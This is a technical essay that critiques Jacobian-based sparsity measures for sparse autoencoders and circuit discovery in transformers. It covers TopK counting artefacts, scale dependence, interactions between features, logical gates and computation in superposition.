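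The 2026 paper separates Jacobian sparsity from activation sparsity by using an activation function that is flat in the middle and curved on either side. Shifting the function up by 1.6 gives every unit on the flat part an activation of 1.6 and a slope of zero. The researchers trained a vision transformer with shifted versions of this function to classify small images from a standard dataset. In most of its MLP blocks, at least 70% of the slopes became zero while at least 70% of the activations were nonzero. Most rows of these layers' single-layer Jacobians would therefore be zero, even though the layers would look dense from their activations alone.

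Activations near zero predict a sparse Jacobian only for functions that are flat near zero. The function tanh is steepest at zero, so a tanh unit with an activation close to zero passes on small changes almost in full.

The 2023 paper explains why a constant nonzero activation can be treated like zero for many purposes. If most units share a known value, one can subtract it from all of them, skip the units that are now zero, and add the constant's total contribution back to the output. The important property is that small changes in a unit's input don't change its activation. The paper also defines *effective gradient sparsity*, which multiplies each unit's slope by the gradient of the loss with respect to its activation. A unit with a nonzero slope can still have a negligible effective gradient if nothing downstream depends much on it. This measure is more relevant to a whole block, where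 an active hidden unit contributes little to an output if its outgoing weight is tiny.

### Counting zeros between TopK SAEs

Most of the zeros in the Jacobian between SAE latents come from the TopK rules. With 32,768 latents on each side and k = 32, at most about one entry in a million can be nonzero. This limit applies to ordinary TopK SAEs as well as Jacobian SAEs, and it would also apply to SAEs trained on a network with random weights.

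Part of this sparsity follows from how Farnik and colleagues define the function, which starts with an extra TopK step. Without that step, each of the 32 active downstream latents could have a nonzero derivative with respect to all 32,768 upstream latents, including inactive ones, so up to one in 1,024 of the Jacobian's entries could be nonzero. They add the step because switching on another latent would leave more than k active, which the SAE never produces. This restriction is sensible, but the zeros it creates are not evidence that the inactive latents would have no effect if they were switched on.

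The share of zeros also depends on the size of the dictionary. For Pythia-160m, the paper uses 49,152 latents on each side with the same k, so at most one Jacobian entry in 2.4 million is nonzero. By this measure the Jacobian looks more than twice as sparse, although each token has the same number of active pairs.

Fillingham and colleagues encountered this problem when comparing SAE designs. Their edge-cutting benchmark has an absolute score and a relative score, which divides by the number of possible edges. Lower scores are better. They warn that inactive features can inflate relative sparsity, while the absolute score can favour small, densely connected dictionaries.

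One of their designs, the Staircase SAE, shows how far the scores can diverge. Each layer's dictionary contains the dictionaries of all earlier layers plus a new batch of latents. The dictionaries before and after the last transformer block of their toy model are four and five times the base size, so there are 20 times as many possible edges. On that block, the Staircase SAEs scored 126% worse than ordinary TopK SAEs on the absolute measure and 89% better on the relative one. The larger denominator accounts for the whole reversal, since 2.26 divided by 20 is about 0.11, an 89% reduction.

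Measuring the Jacobian's sparsity among only the active latents is more informative. Farnik and colleagues report their results this way, counting k × k entries as 100%. On this scale, trained Pythia models had sparser Jacobians than copies whose weights had been reset to random values. This held for both kinds of SAE, and the Jacobian penalty made a bigger relative difference in the trained models. Because k was the same throughout, the TopK count cannot explain the result.

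### Different inputs have different zeros

Even if the Jacobian is sparse on every input, the edges may be dense overall. In the four-unit layer above, the input (−1, −1, −1) reverses the sign of every unit's input, so unit 1 turns off and the other three turn on. The Jacobian at this input is nonzero in exactly the nine places where it was zero before. Together, the two inputs reveal all 12 edges.

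Across many inputs, few units stay inactive. If each unit were active on a random 7.3% of inputs, the average for Nemotron-H, about 98% of units would have been active at least once after 50 inputs. Real units are not independent, and some are active much less often than others. But the 2023 paper by Peng and colleagues cites earlier experiments in which every neuron was active on some sample, so dead neurons do not explain activation sparsity. Some methods speed up a model by not loading the weights of inactive units, but as Zhu and colleagues note, these methods do not carry over to training because different tokens activate different units.

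The union need not be dense. In the simulated robots that Pandaram and colleagues studied, the share of zeros in the Jacobian clustered around a few values, which suggests that the same few patterns kept recurring. If a system uses only a handful of masks, many edges may never appear. A sparse Jacobian at each input does not show whether a language model does this, because that depends on how the masks vary across its whole range of inputs.

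### Counting dependencies and activity separately

One way to avoid the confusion is to find the connections that matter to each neuron over a whole dataset, then ask how many of them are active at once. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, did this for four sizes of GPT-2 and for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a newer small model. The input to an MLP neuron is a sum of contributions from earlier neurons, attention outputs and embeddings, divided by a normalising factor. Each contribution is the component's activation times a fixed dot product between its output direction and the neuron's input weights. The score for component s and neuron i is the variance of that contribution:

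R_si = (w_i · u_s)² · Var(ĉ_s),

where w_i is the neuron's input weights, u_s is the component's output direction and ĉ_s is its activation after normalisation.

For each neuron, they kept the highest-scoring components at their real values and set the rest to their averages. They used the same selection on every input, so it did not depend on which components were active. With 5% of the components kept, a randomly chosen token on which the neuron was active scored higher under the altered input than a randomly chosen inactive one more than 90% of the time in most layers. Keeping a random 25% instead gave only about 70 to 86% in the middle layers, so redundancy among the inputs does not explain the result. In the first layer, as little as 1% was enough because token embeddings dominate its input.

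Activation sparsity narrows this further. If 10% of upstream neurons matter to a given neuron and 5% are active on a given input, about 0.5% are both relevant and active, assuming relevant neurons are active no more often than the others. The true share may be higher, because the score favours components whose activations vary a lot. Knittel and Pfister also tested the overlap without this assumption, by resetting all but the top 5% of activations in each upstream layer to a typical inactive value. The results hardly changed, so a small set of components that are both relevant and active seems to be enough.

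The selected set of components is enough to reproduce the neuron's activity, but other sets might work as well, and a component outside the set may still have an effect when it departs from its average. Applying the selections in all layers at once let errors build up through the network, but the model's predictions remained close to the original at moderate sparsity. As the selections shrank, they lost their advantage over a simple pruning rule that ranks components by the variance of their activations and ignores the target neuron. This happened with 5 to 10% of components kept in the two smaller GPT-2 models, around 15% in the two larger ones, and 15 to 25% in Qwen.

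These percentages also describe contributions rather than derivatives. An inactive upstream neuron contributes nothing, but if the normalising factor is held fixed, the derivative of a downstream neuron's input with respect to the upstream activation is w_i · u_s divided by that factor, whether the upstream neuron is on or off. Inactivity makes the derivative zero only when it is taken one step further back, with respect to the upstream neuron's own input.

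### Does a smaller Jacobian count as a sparser one?

Farnik and colleagues count the Jacobian entries above a threshold, but this count depends on scale. Halving the output of an MLP block halves every entry of its Jacobian, so fewer entries pass the threshold even though the block combines its inputs exactly as before.

The paper anticipates the objection and replies with Lp norms, defined as

‖J‖_p = (Σ |J_ij|^p)^(1/p).

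For p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute values. As p grows, the largest entries dominate, and in the limit only the largest one counts. The norms distinguish uniform shrinkage from concentration where a threshold of 0.15 does not:

| Entries | Number above 0.15 | L1 | L2 | L4 | Largest | L4 ÷ L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
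| 0.4, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.98 |

Farnik and colleagues could tell that their penalty mostly concentrates the Jacobian in fewer entries, because it lowered the L1 and L2 norms but barely changed the L4 norm or the largest entry. Uniform shrinkage would have reduced all four by the same proportion.

The reply is less complete for the comparison between trained and random networks, because the paper makes that comparison by counting entries above a threshold. If training had only made the block's effects smaller, the trained network would have fewer large entries even though their relative sizes hadn't changed. A better test would use a measure that uniform scaling doesn't change, such as the ratio L4 ÷ L2 or kurtosis (the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance).

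No such ratio corrects for differences in scale between features. If one direction in the block's output had values ten times as large, and later layers divided by ten to compensate, the network would compute the same function. But the activations of the SAE latent for that direction would be ten times as large, and so would the entries in its row of the Jacobian. A matrix with equal entries everywhere would then look concentrated in one row. Multiplying each entry by the standard deviation of the upstream latent and dividing by that of the downstream latent removes the dependence on scale, because the units cancel.

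Cutting edges also avoids the issue, since setting a latent to zero means the same thing in any units. But Fillingham and colleagues point out that the edge-cutting score reflects both how few edges the SAEs need and how well they reconstruct the activations, and describe a modified version meant to measure the edges alone.

### Controls

A fair comparison of Jacobian sparsity should control for how often latents are active. The simplest step is to average each entry only over tokens on which both latents are active. In the Pythia-70m sample, the median pair of latents had a nonzero entry on three tokens, but the mean was 179 because a few pairs were active together very often. Suppose two pairs each have a slope of 0.1 whenever they are active, but one is active on 3 tokens and the other on 3,000. Averaging over all tokens would make the second pair's connection look a thousand times as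 strong.

The number of active hidden units should match as well, because summing over fewer units tends to make the Jacobian's entries smaller. One can compare only inputs with similar numbers of active units, or switch off randomly chosen units in the denser case until the counts match. Switching units off requires no retraining, because the mask appears explicitly in the formula for the Jacobian.

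Shuffling the weights while keeping the masks fixed tests whether the Jacobian's sparsity depends on how the weights are arranged. For a single ReLU layer with dense weights, shuffling does not change the number of zeros, which confirms that the zeros carry no information about the connections. For latents on either side of an MLP block, one would shuffle the two outer matrices in the closed form and see whether the active entries become less concentrated. If they do not, the masks and the sizes of the weights are enough to explain the sparsity. Resetting a whole network to random weights, as Farnik and colleagues did, is a broader test because it also changes the activations and requires new SAEs, so a difference could come from the weights, the activations or the SAEs.

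### Sparse weights

The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* distinguishes the three terms. Activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally. Circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most others. Weight sparsity means that most weights are zero, which guarantees circuit sparsity if the features are the network's own neurons and residual channels. The post classifies Jacobian SAEs as an attempt at circuit sparsity.

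A zero weight removes a connection for every input, whereas an inactive unit blocks the paths through it only for the current input. Suppose a block has 4,096 hidden units and a random one in 1,000 weights in each matrix is nonzero. A path from one input coordinate to one output coordinate through a particular hidden unit needs two nonzero weights, so it exists with probability one in a million. About 99.6% of the entries in the block's Jacobian are then zero on every input. If a quarter of the hidden units are active, the nonzero share falls from 0.4% to about 0.1%, and only this further drop depends on the input.

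In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one in 1,000 weights ended up nonzero. They imposed activation sparsity separately and more mildly, with one in four activations nonzero. Weight sparsity and activation sparsity are still not independent, because sparser weights also made the activations in the residual stream more concentrated, as measured by kurtosis.

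An edge in these models is a nonzero weight, so counting edges requires no threshold or correction for scale. The circuit for each of 20 simple coding tasks is the smallest set of nodes found that could do the task with the rest fixed at their average activations. These circuits have about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss. One circuit, which closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four main components have only 41 edges to the rest of the network. Removing the circuits' nodes while leaving everything else intact severely damaged performance, so here there is evidence that the connections are necessary as well as sufficient.

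These sparse models are very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues doubt they will ever match the most capable models. They also report preliminary results from training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small networks that translate between the two models' activations.

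## Linear in each feature is not linear in all of them

A slope at one input is useful for mapping connections only if it also predicts the effect of larger changes. Farnik and colleagues raise this objection themselves: a pessimist might say that a latent with a tiny slope could still have a large effect when it changes a lot. Their reply is the strongest published defence of Jacobian measures. It has three steps:

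1. The slope of a linear function is the same everywhere, so one derivative gives the effect of a change of any size.
2. The function from upstream latents to downstream latents is mostly linear.
3. Jacobian entries therefore measure the real dependence between latents, and Jacobian sparsity is a good approximation of sparsity in the computation.

The first step is true by definition. If c = 2a + 1, removing a lowers c by exactly 2a, and if the slope is zero, a has no effect at any value. The second step is the weak point because the evidence for it comes from changing one latent at a time, and a function can be linear in each latent separately without being linear in all of them together.

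### Changing one latent at a time

For the main experiment, Farnik and colleagues randomly picked one upstream and one downstream latent from those active on a real token. They varied the upstream latent's activation, held the other upstream latents at their observed activations, and recorded the downstream latent's response. The varied activation ranged from 0 to 5, or to the latent's actual activation plus 1 when that was higher (about 8% of cases). The median activation was 2.5, so the range typically runs from removing the latent to doubling its activation.

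Of 10,000 such curves, 88% were straight lines. Another 10% had the shape of a JumpReLU, which stays at zero up to a threshold and then jumps onto a straight line. Most of the remaining 2% bent gently. The results were similar in other layers and in three sizes of Pythia. Straight lines were more common with Jacobian SAEs than with ordinary ones, so the Jacobian penalty seems to make the block's responses more linear.

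The researchers also compared the Jacobian directly with the effect of a large change. At layer 15 of Pythia-410m, they subtracted 1 from an upstream latent, and the size of the downstream change matched the size of the Jacobian entry almost exactly for 97.7% of 10 million pairs.

Most of the failures were pairs with a slope near zero and a large effect. In a sample of 10,000 pairs from layer 3 of Pythia-70m, 97.5% matched, 2.1% failed in this way and 0.4% failed in other ways. The cause is usually a JumpReLU-like curve. If the upstream latent is just above the threshold, subtracting 1 takes it below, and the downstream latent drops to zero.

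Such pairs make up only 2.1% of the 1,024 active pairs on each token, but that is still about 21 pairs. A map that kept only the 50 largest Jacobian entries would probably leave out all 21, despite their large effects.

The experiment is still evidence that, for latents active on real inputs, a Jacobian entry usually gives the effect of reducing or removing that one latent while the others stay fixed. This was not guaranteed, since the GELU units in the MLP could have bent the curves much more. The result largely answers the pessimist, but only for single edges near observed inputs.

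### Why straight curves do not rule out interactions

The product ab is linear in a when b is fixed and linear in b when a is fixed, so the Jacobian's prediction fails only when both features change.

More generally, if a function of a and b is linear in a for every value of b, and linear in b for every value of a, it must have the form

f(a, b) = α + βa + γb + δab.

A function that is linear in each of two features x and y has the form α + βx + γy + δxy, and it is linear in both together only if δ is zero. The value and two slopes at a single input are three numbers, too few to determine the four coefficients. With more features, the general form has a coefficient for every subset of them. For 32 active latents, that is about 4.3 billion coefficients, while the value and slopes at one input give only 33 numbers.

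Farnik and colleagues also estimated second derivatives by measuring how the slope changed over steps of 0.005 in one latent. The result was effectively zero for the vast majority of curves. But the experiment measured only second derivatives with respect to a single latent, ∂²c/∂a², which are the diagonal entries of the Hessian. For c = ab, the diagonal entries are zero and the off-diagonal entry, ∂²c/∂a∂b, is 1. The Hessian of one downstream latent with respect to 32 upstream latents has 32 diagonal entries and 496 distinct off-diagonal ones.

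A defender could reply that, because of how an MLP block is built, a linear response to each feature is some evidence against interactions. Suppose a hidden unit computes σ(pa + qb), where σ is smooth. Its second derivatives are p²σ″ in a and q²σ″ in b, and its mixed derivative is pqσ″. The square of the mixed derivative equals the product of the other two, so a single unit cannot make a and b interact without also responding nonlinearly to each.

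The reply fails when several units contribute, because their curvatures can cancel in each latent separately while their mixed derivatives add up. The identity

ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)²

shows how. Each square is curved in a and in b, but the difference is curved in neither. GELU units can do almost the same thing, because GELU(x) + GELU(−x) is close to a parabola near zero. Take four units with inputs ±0.05(a + b) and ±0.05(a − b), and give the first two an outgoing weight of 125.3 and the other two −125.3. At (3, 2) their total output is 5.93, against a true product of 6, and removing either feature brings it to zero. With b fixed at 2, the output is 4.96 at a = 2.5 and 9.76 at a = 5, which is very nearly a straight line.

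How often trained blocks contain cancellations like this has to be measured, but some of Farnik and colleagues' statistics suggest that joint effects are present. If a downstream latent is linear in a, its slope does not depend on a, so any difference in that slope between two inputs must come from the other latents. At layer 15 of Pythia-410m, the median pair had an average absolute slope of 0.00068 and a standard deviation of 0.00026, so the slope seems to vary by more than a third of its typical size.

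This comparison is rough because the two medians may belong to different pairs, and the median pair had a nonzero entry on only six tokens. Slopes this small also have little effect on the output. The same comparison for the strongest edges would be a better test of whether the important connections depend on context.

### Weak interactions can add up

Even if every pair of latents interacted only slightly, the Jacobian could be wrong about larger groups. Suppose 32 upstream latents all have an activation of 2.5, and a downstream latent equals their sum plus 0.01 times the product of each pair. The sum is 80 and the 496 pairwise terms add 31, so the output is 111. The slope in each latent is 1.775, so removing one latent lowers the output by 4.44, exactly as the Jacobian predicts.

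The mixed difference for any pair is 0.0625, or 1.4% of the effect of a single removal, small enough that a researcher might reasonably dismiss it as noise. The Jacobian predicts that removing all 32 latents will lower the output by 142, but the true drop is 111. It overestimates the drop by 28%, even though every one-latent curve is straight and every pair is close to additive.

Interpretability researchers often change many features at once. To test a circuit, they keep a few features and remove the rest, so they need to know how accurate the Jacobian is when a group of features changes together.

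### The missing test

A direct test would measure mixed differences with the same SAEs and the same MLP block. This would take a modest amount of compute, but no published experiment on Jacobian SAEs appears to have done it. For each token, one would compute the downstream latents with all 32 active upstream latents present, then with each one removed, then with each pair removed, which takes 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 runs of a single block. Each run gives all 32 active downstream latents, so one token yields 496 × 32 = 15,872 mixed differences. 1,000 tokens from different documents would yield about 15.9 million, more than the number of pairs in the subtraction experiment.

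The raw mixed differences need a common scale. Let Δ_a and Δ_b be the effects of removing each latent alone and Δ_ab the effect of removing both. One option is

R = |Δ_ab − Δ_a − Δ_b| / (|Δ_a| + |Δ_b| + |Δ_ab|),

which always lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 for a sum and 1/3 for the product ab. It is 1 if either latent alone is enough to keep the downstream latent on, because then neither single removal has any effect. Cases where all three effects are negligible should be left out, since R would mostly reflect rounding error.

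The natural baseline is the Jacobian's error for single removals on the same tokens. If the Jacobian's error for pairs were no larger relative to the true change, the defence would extend to pairs. Running the test on ordinary TopK SAEs too would show whether the Jacobian penalty, which does not directly target interactions, still affects them. It would also help to record each downstream latent's score before the TopK rule and its activation afterwards. The score is a weighted sum of the block's outputs plus a constant, so a mixed difference in the score must come from the MLP. A mixed difference that appears only in the activation comes from the TopK rule.

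An average over random pairs could hide the interactions that matter most. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right name. Some attention heads normally perform the task, and others take over when those are missing. Removing all eleven heads together lowered the model's margin for the right name by 1.30, while the effects of removing each one separately added up to only 0.67. For a random set of eleven heads, the effects were approximately additive. A test on latents should therefore report the largest values of R as well as the typical ones, and include pairs of latents with similar effects, since they might back each other up.

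The measurement should also include larger groups, say of 4, 8, 16 and 32 latents. The closest existing measurement is by Li, who added up first-order predictions for several SAE latents in Pythia-70m, applied the TopK rule to the result, and compared it with the true change at the next layer. The median error was 12% of the size of the true change for one latent, 35% for two and 67% for all 16 active latents. Interactions between latents would produce this pattern, but the errors also include curvature in the response to single latents. The predictions also cross a whole transformer block, including attention, so they do not isolate the MLP that Farnik and colleagues studied. Ma and colleagues measure joint effects separately from individual ones, but on the model's behaviour rather than on downstream latents.

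### SCALAR: cutting many edges at once

The SCALAR benchmark, which Fillingham and colleagues ran on their small Shakespeare model, does change many latents together. For a pair of SAEs on either side of an MLP, the procedure is:

1. Score every edge by integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, using five points along the path, and take the RMS over 576 sampled activations.
2. Keep the n strongest edges. For each downstream latent, set every upstream latent without a surviving edge to it to zero, run the MLP, and record only that downstream latent.
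3. Run the rest of the model on the resulting latents and measure how far its predictions are from the original model's, using KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions), averaged over 50 prompts.
4. Repeat for 35 values of n, from 1 to all 262,144 edges, and take the area under the curve of divergence against n.

A low score means that the model's predictions survive with few edges.

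| Layer | TopK SAEs | Jacobian SAEs | Change with Jacobian SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 977 | 6,860 | 602% worse |
| 1 | 55,500 | 41,900 | 24.5% better |
| 2 | 157,000 | 142,000 | 9.55% better |
| 3 | 135,000 | 154,000 | 14.07% worse |
| Total | 348,500 | 344,800 | 1.1% better |

The paper's aggregate gain of 8.54% appears to come from a unit error. Its summary table gives the scores for layers 0 and 1 in units of 10,000 and for layers 2 and 3 in units of 100,000. Adding the printed numbers without converting them gives exactly 8.54%. In common units, the gain is about 1%, well within the error bars.

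Even that small gain may be overstated. Fillingham and colleagues trained Jacobian SAEs with 12 different penalties in each layer and reported whichever scored best on the benchmark itself, but they did not select the TopK SAEs this way.

They offer two explanations for the poor result at layer 0. The smallest penalty they tried raised the score from about 980 to 7,330, so an even smaller one may work better. Or the first and last layers may be harder to make sparse with a Jacobian penalty. The second explanation fits layer 3, where stronger penalties generally made the score worse.

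Reconstruction error also contributes to the weak results. To measure the edges alone, Fillingham and colleagues modified the benchmark to compute divergence from the predictions of the model with both SAEs in place and all edges intact, rather than from those of the original model. At layer 2, this modified score fell from 102,700 without a penalty to 9,500 with the strongest one, while the standard score rose from 156,900 to 402,700. The strongest penalty therefore let fewer edges reproduce what the SAEs computed, but it made the SAEs much less faithful to the original model. At layer 3, every penalty worsened even the modified score.

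SCALAR bears on the linearity argument only indirectly. It cuts edges in groups, so interactions can affect its score, but the score does not separate their effect from that of bad rankings or poor reconstruction. Functions with strong interactions can also score better than functions with none. If each downstream latent were the product of two upstream latents, two edges per latent would reproduce it perfectly, and the score could be very low (lower is better). If each were a plain sum of 20 equally important latents, it would need ten times as many edges and score worse, despite having no interactions. A test for interactions would cut the edges into a downstream latent both separately and together, and compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones.

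## AND, OR and XOR: logical combinations of features

Many features depend on others in a roughly logical way. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* (Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, 2024) gives the example of a vision model that detects a car by checking for wheels at the bottom of the image AND windows at the top. If each feature is either present or absent, there are only four possible inputs, so we can compare the Jacobian's predictions with every possible change.

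### Three small circuits

Let a and b be 1 when present and 0 when absent. One or two ReLU units are enough to compute each of these functions:

- AND = ReLU(2a + 2b − 3), which is 1 only if both features are present
- OR = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2a − 2b), which is 1 if at least one is present
- XOR = OR − AND, which is 1 if exactly one is present

In the table, flipping a feature means changing it from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The predictions are first-order.

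| Function | (a, b) | Value | Jacobian | Flip a: true | Predicted | Flip both: true | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| AND | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | (1, 1) | 1 | (2, 2) | −1 | −2 | −1 | −4 |
| OR | (0, 0) | 0 | (2, 2) | +1 | +2 | +1 | +4 |
| OR | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
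| OR | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| XOR | (0, 0) | 0 | (2, 2) | +1 | +2 | 0 | +4 |
| XOR | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | (1, 1) | 0 | (−2, −2) | +1 | +2 | 0 | +4 |

The Jacobian of AND is zero unless both features are present. At (0, 1), it is zero even though adding feature a would switch the output on. At (1, 1), AND has the same value and Jacobian as the sum 2a + 2b − 3, and the first-order prediction for removing one feature is twice the true effect.

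The Jacobian of OR is zero at (1, 1), although the output depends on both features. Deleting features one at a time would miss this dependence too, because either feature is enough to keep the output unchanged. The Jacobian is even more misleading for XOR at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where it is zero although flipping either feature changes the output.

An AND with both inputs off and an OR with both inputs on can therefore look as if they have missing edges, and an AND with both inputs on can look like addition. The mixed difference distinguishes the functions because it is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for XOR.

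The size of a slope is also a poor guide to the size of an effect. ReLU(sa + sb − 2s + 1) computes AND for any s above 1, and its slope in each input at (1, 1) is s. With s = 10, a linear estimate from the Jacobian is that removing one feature lowers the output by 10, but the actual drop is 1.

Averaging over inputs doesn't solve the problem. If a and b are each present on half the inputs, independently, AND and OR both have an average slope of 0.5 in each feature. XOR's average slope is zero because the slopes at (0, 0) and (1, 1) cancel. If each feature is present on only 1% of inputs, the average slope is 1.96 for OR but 0.0002 for AND, since the features occur together on one input in 10,000.

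The high average for OR comes entirely from inputs where both features are absent. Jacobian SAEs leave out slopes with respect to inactive latents, and a score that multiplies each slope by the feature's activation is zero for an absent feature, so either method would give OR no edges at any of the four inputs. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) find the edges because the path crosses the sloped region, but they assign 0.5 to each feature for both AND and OR.

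### Computing many ANDs with few neurons

The AND circuit above uses one unit per pair of features. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so computing every AND this way would take about half a million units. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni showed that far fewer units can be enough if only a few features are present at a time. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives formal proofs of this idea.

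In the basic construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a constant of −1, so it is active only if at least two features in its subset are present. The average of all the neurons that read both feature k and feature l approximates the AND of the two. If both are present, each of these neurons has an activation of at least 1. If only k is present, a neuron is active only if it also reads another feature that is present, which is rare, so the average stays near zero. For a fixed error and a fixed limit on how many features are present, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m, where m is the number of features. If the features are themselves in superposition, the number grows roughly as m^(2/3).

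A linear readout of the input can already approximate AND, since a + b is larger when both features are present, but Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni argue that it is too inaccurate for further computation. Any weighted sum plus a constant has a mixed difference of 0, while AND has a mixed difference of 1. The errors at the four inputs must make up this difference, so at least one of them must be 1/4 or more. The function (a + b)/2 − 1/4 achieves this limit. For XOR the limit is 1/2, so no linear readout does better than always answering 1/2.

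Suppose 3 out of 100 features are present in these constructions. Of the 4,950 ANDs, 3 have both features present, 291 have one and 4,656 have neither. If the constant is slightly below −1, so that no neuron is exactly at its corner, nearly all the neurons that compute the 4,947 unmet ANDs have zero slope. The Jacobian would make those outputs look almost disconnected from their inputs. If the three features are chosen at random, both features of a given pair are present on only one input in 1,650, so even a large sample may contain few inputs where the Jacobian shows the pair's connections to its AND.

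The few met ANDs instead each have many weak edges that are only interference. The neurons that read both k and l are active, and some of them also read unrelated features. The slope with respect to an unrelated feature equals the share of these active neurons that read it.

### The same function can have different slopes

Gradient descent may find a different circuit from the theoretical construction, in which most first-layer weights are zero. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a one-layer ReLU network with a linear readout to compute all pairwise ANDs of 100 features, with three present at a time. Nearly every first-layer weight took one of two values, around 0.1 and −0.25 in a representative case, and every neuron contributed to every output.

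For any pair of features, the neurons fall into four classes according to which weight they give each feature. With a constant of 0.05 and other features ignored, they are

- A = ReLU(0.1a + 0.1b + 0.05)
- B₁ = ReLU(0.1a − 0.25b + 0.05)
- B₂ = ReLU(−0.25a + 0.1b + 0.05)
- C = ReLU(−0.25a − 0.25b + 0.05)

and 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) is exactly AND at all four inputs. A different readout of the same neurons, (20/3)(B₁ + B₂) − (40/3)C, gives XOR. Differentiating these formulas gives very different Jacobians from those of the small circuits:

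| (a, b) | AND, one unit | AND, dense circuit | XOR, two units | XOR, dense circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (2.33, 2.33) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1.4) | (0, 0) | (0.67, −1.67) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1.4, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1.67, 0.67) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (0.4, 0.4) | (−2, −2) | (0, 0) |

So an unmet AND doesn't always look like a missing edge. When only a is present, the dense circuit has a large slope in the missing feature b. A method that ignores absent features would still drop that slope, leaving only the zero slope in a. At (1, 1), removing one feature lowers the output by 1. The one-unit circuit's slope overstates this drop, while the dense circuit's slope puts it at 0.4. The mixed differences are the same in both circuits because they depend only on the output values.

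Hänni and colleagues prove that a suitable linear readout can recover every pairwise AND from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights and no constants. If only a is present, the expected slope of the readout for a AND b is zero in a and positive in b, as in the dense circuit. Newgas also found similar readouts after freezing the first layer at random values.

The dense circuit depends on sparse features. When around ten or more of the 100 features were present, training tended to produce poorer solutions, especially in networks with no more neurons than features. One of these solutions was roughly 0.4(a + b), which has no interaction between a and b. It is still unclear how much language models compute in this compressed way. Even in toy models, the evidence can be misleading. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* re-examines a network that had seemed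 to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, and finds that its advantage came from an unintended mixing of inputs in the training labels.

### Gates in circuit discovery

Researchers who search for circuits in language models face the same problem with real components. They compare a *clean* prompt, on which the model does some task, with a *corrupted* one that changes the answer. In one common task, the clean prompt says that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a drink to someone, so the answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Alice". The researchers then either run the clean prompt with a component's activation from the corrupted prompt (noising) or run the corrupted prompt with the component's activation from the clean prompt (denoising).

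*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts a component's incoming edges into three kinds of gate. In an AND gate, the component needs all of its inputs. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, the inputs have separate effects that add up. Noising finds AND gates because removing any one input breaks them, but it has trouble finding OR gates because the remaining inputs are still enough. Denoising finds OR gates because restoring any one input is enough, but restoring only one input to an AND gate has no effect.

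How much of a gate a method recovers also depends on how it searches:

| Gate | Noising, greedy search or learned mask | Noising, first-order | Denoising, greedy search or learned mask | Denoising, first-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | All edges | All edges | One edge | No edges |
| OR | One edge | No edges | All edges | All edges |
| ADDER | All edges | All edges | All edges | All edges |

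Greedy search tests edges in turn and permanently removes any that seem unimportant. It removes the first edge of an OR gate because doing so has no effect, and it keeps the last remaining edge because that edge has become essential. Which edge it keeps depends on the search order. A learned mask also keeps one edge, but the choice depends on the mask's starting values. Edge attribution patching, the first-order method in the comparison, multiplies each activation's change by the gradient, with everything else fixed. It gives an OR gate's edges a score of zero in the clean run because the slopes there are zero, as they are for OR at (1, 1) above.

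Even without a derivative, a method that measured the exact effect of removing each edge would miss the OR gate if it put each edge back before testing the next. Greedy search finds one edge because it doesn't put back the edges it has already removed, so it eventually tests the effect of removing edges together.

To find all three kinds, Chen and colleagues ran a method with both noising and denoising. They labeled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did. In GPT-2 small, they removed one or two edges into the same component, repeating this 30 times per component. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. These results are what one would expect if the labels were broadly right.

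Repeating the search with 30 random seeds also revealed the arbitrary choice among OR edges. On the Mary and John task, 1,000-edge circuits found by noising alone differed from one another by more edges than those found by the combined method. On average, they differed by 21.8 more edges with greedy search and 89.6 more with learned masks, but only 4.7 more with the first-order method. The first-order method seems more consistent because it leaves out OR edges instead of choosing among them.

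If one search keeps more edges than the other, ADDER edges get mislabelled as AND or OR, so the method has to assume that circuits of equal size are comparable. The proportions of the three kinds of edge also vary with the search method. Greedy search produced similar numbers of each, while learned masks produced mostly ADDER edges, so neither count shows how common interactions are in GPT-2.

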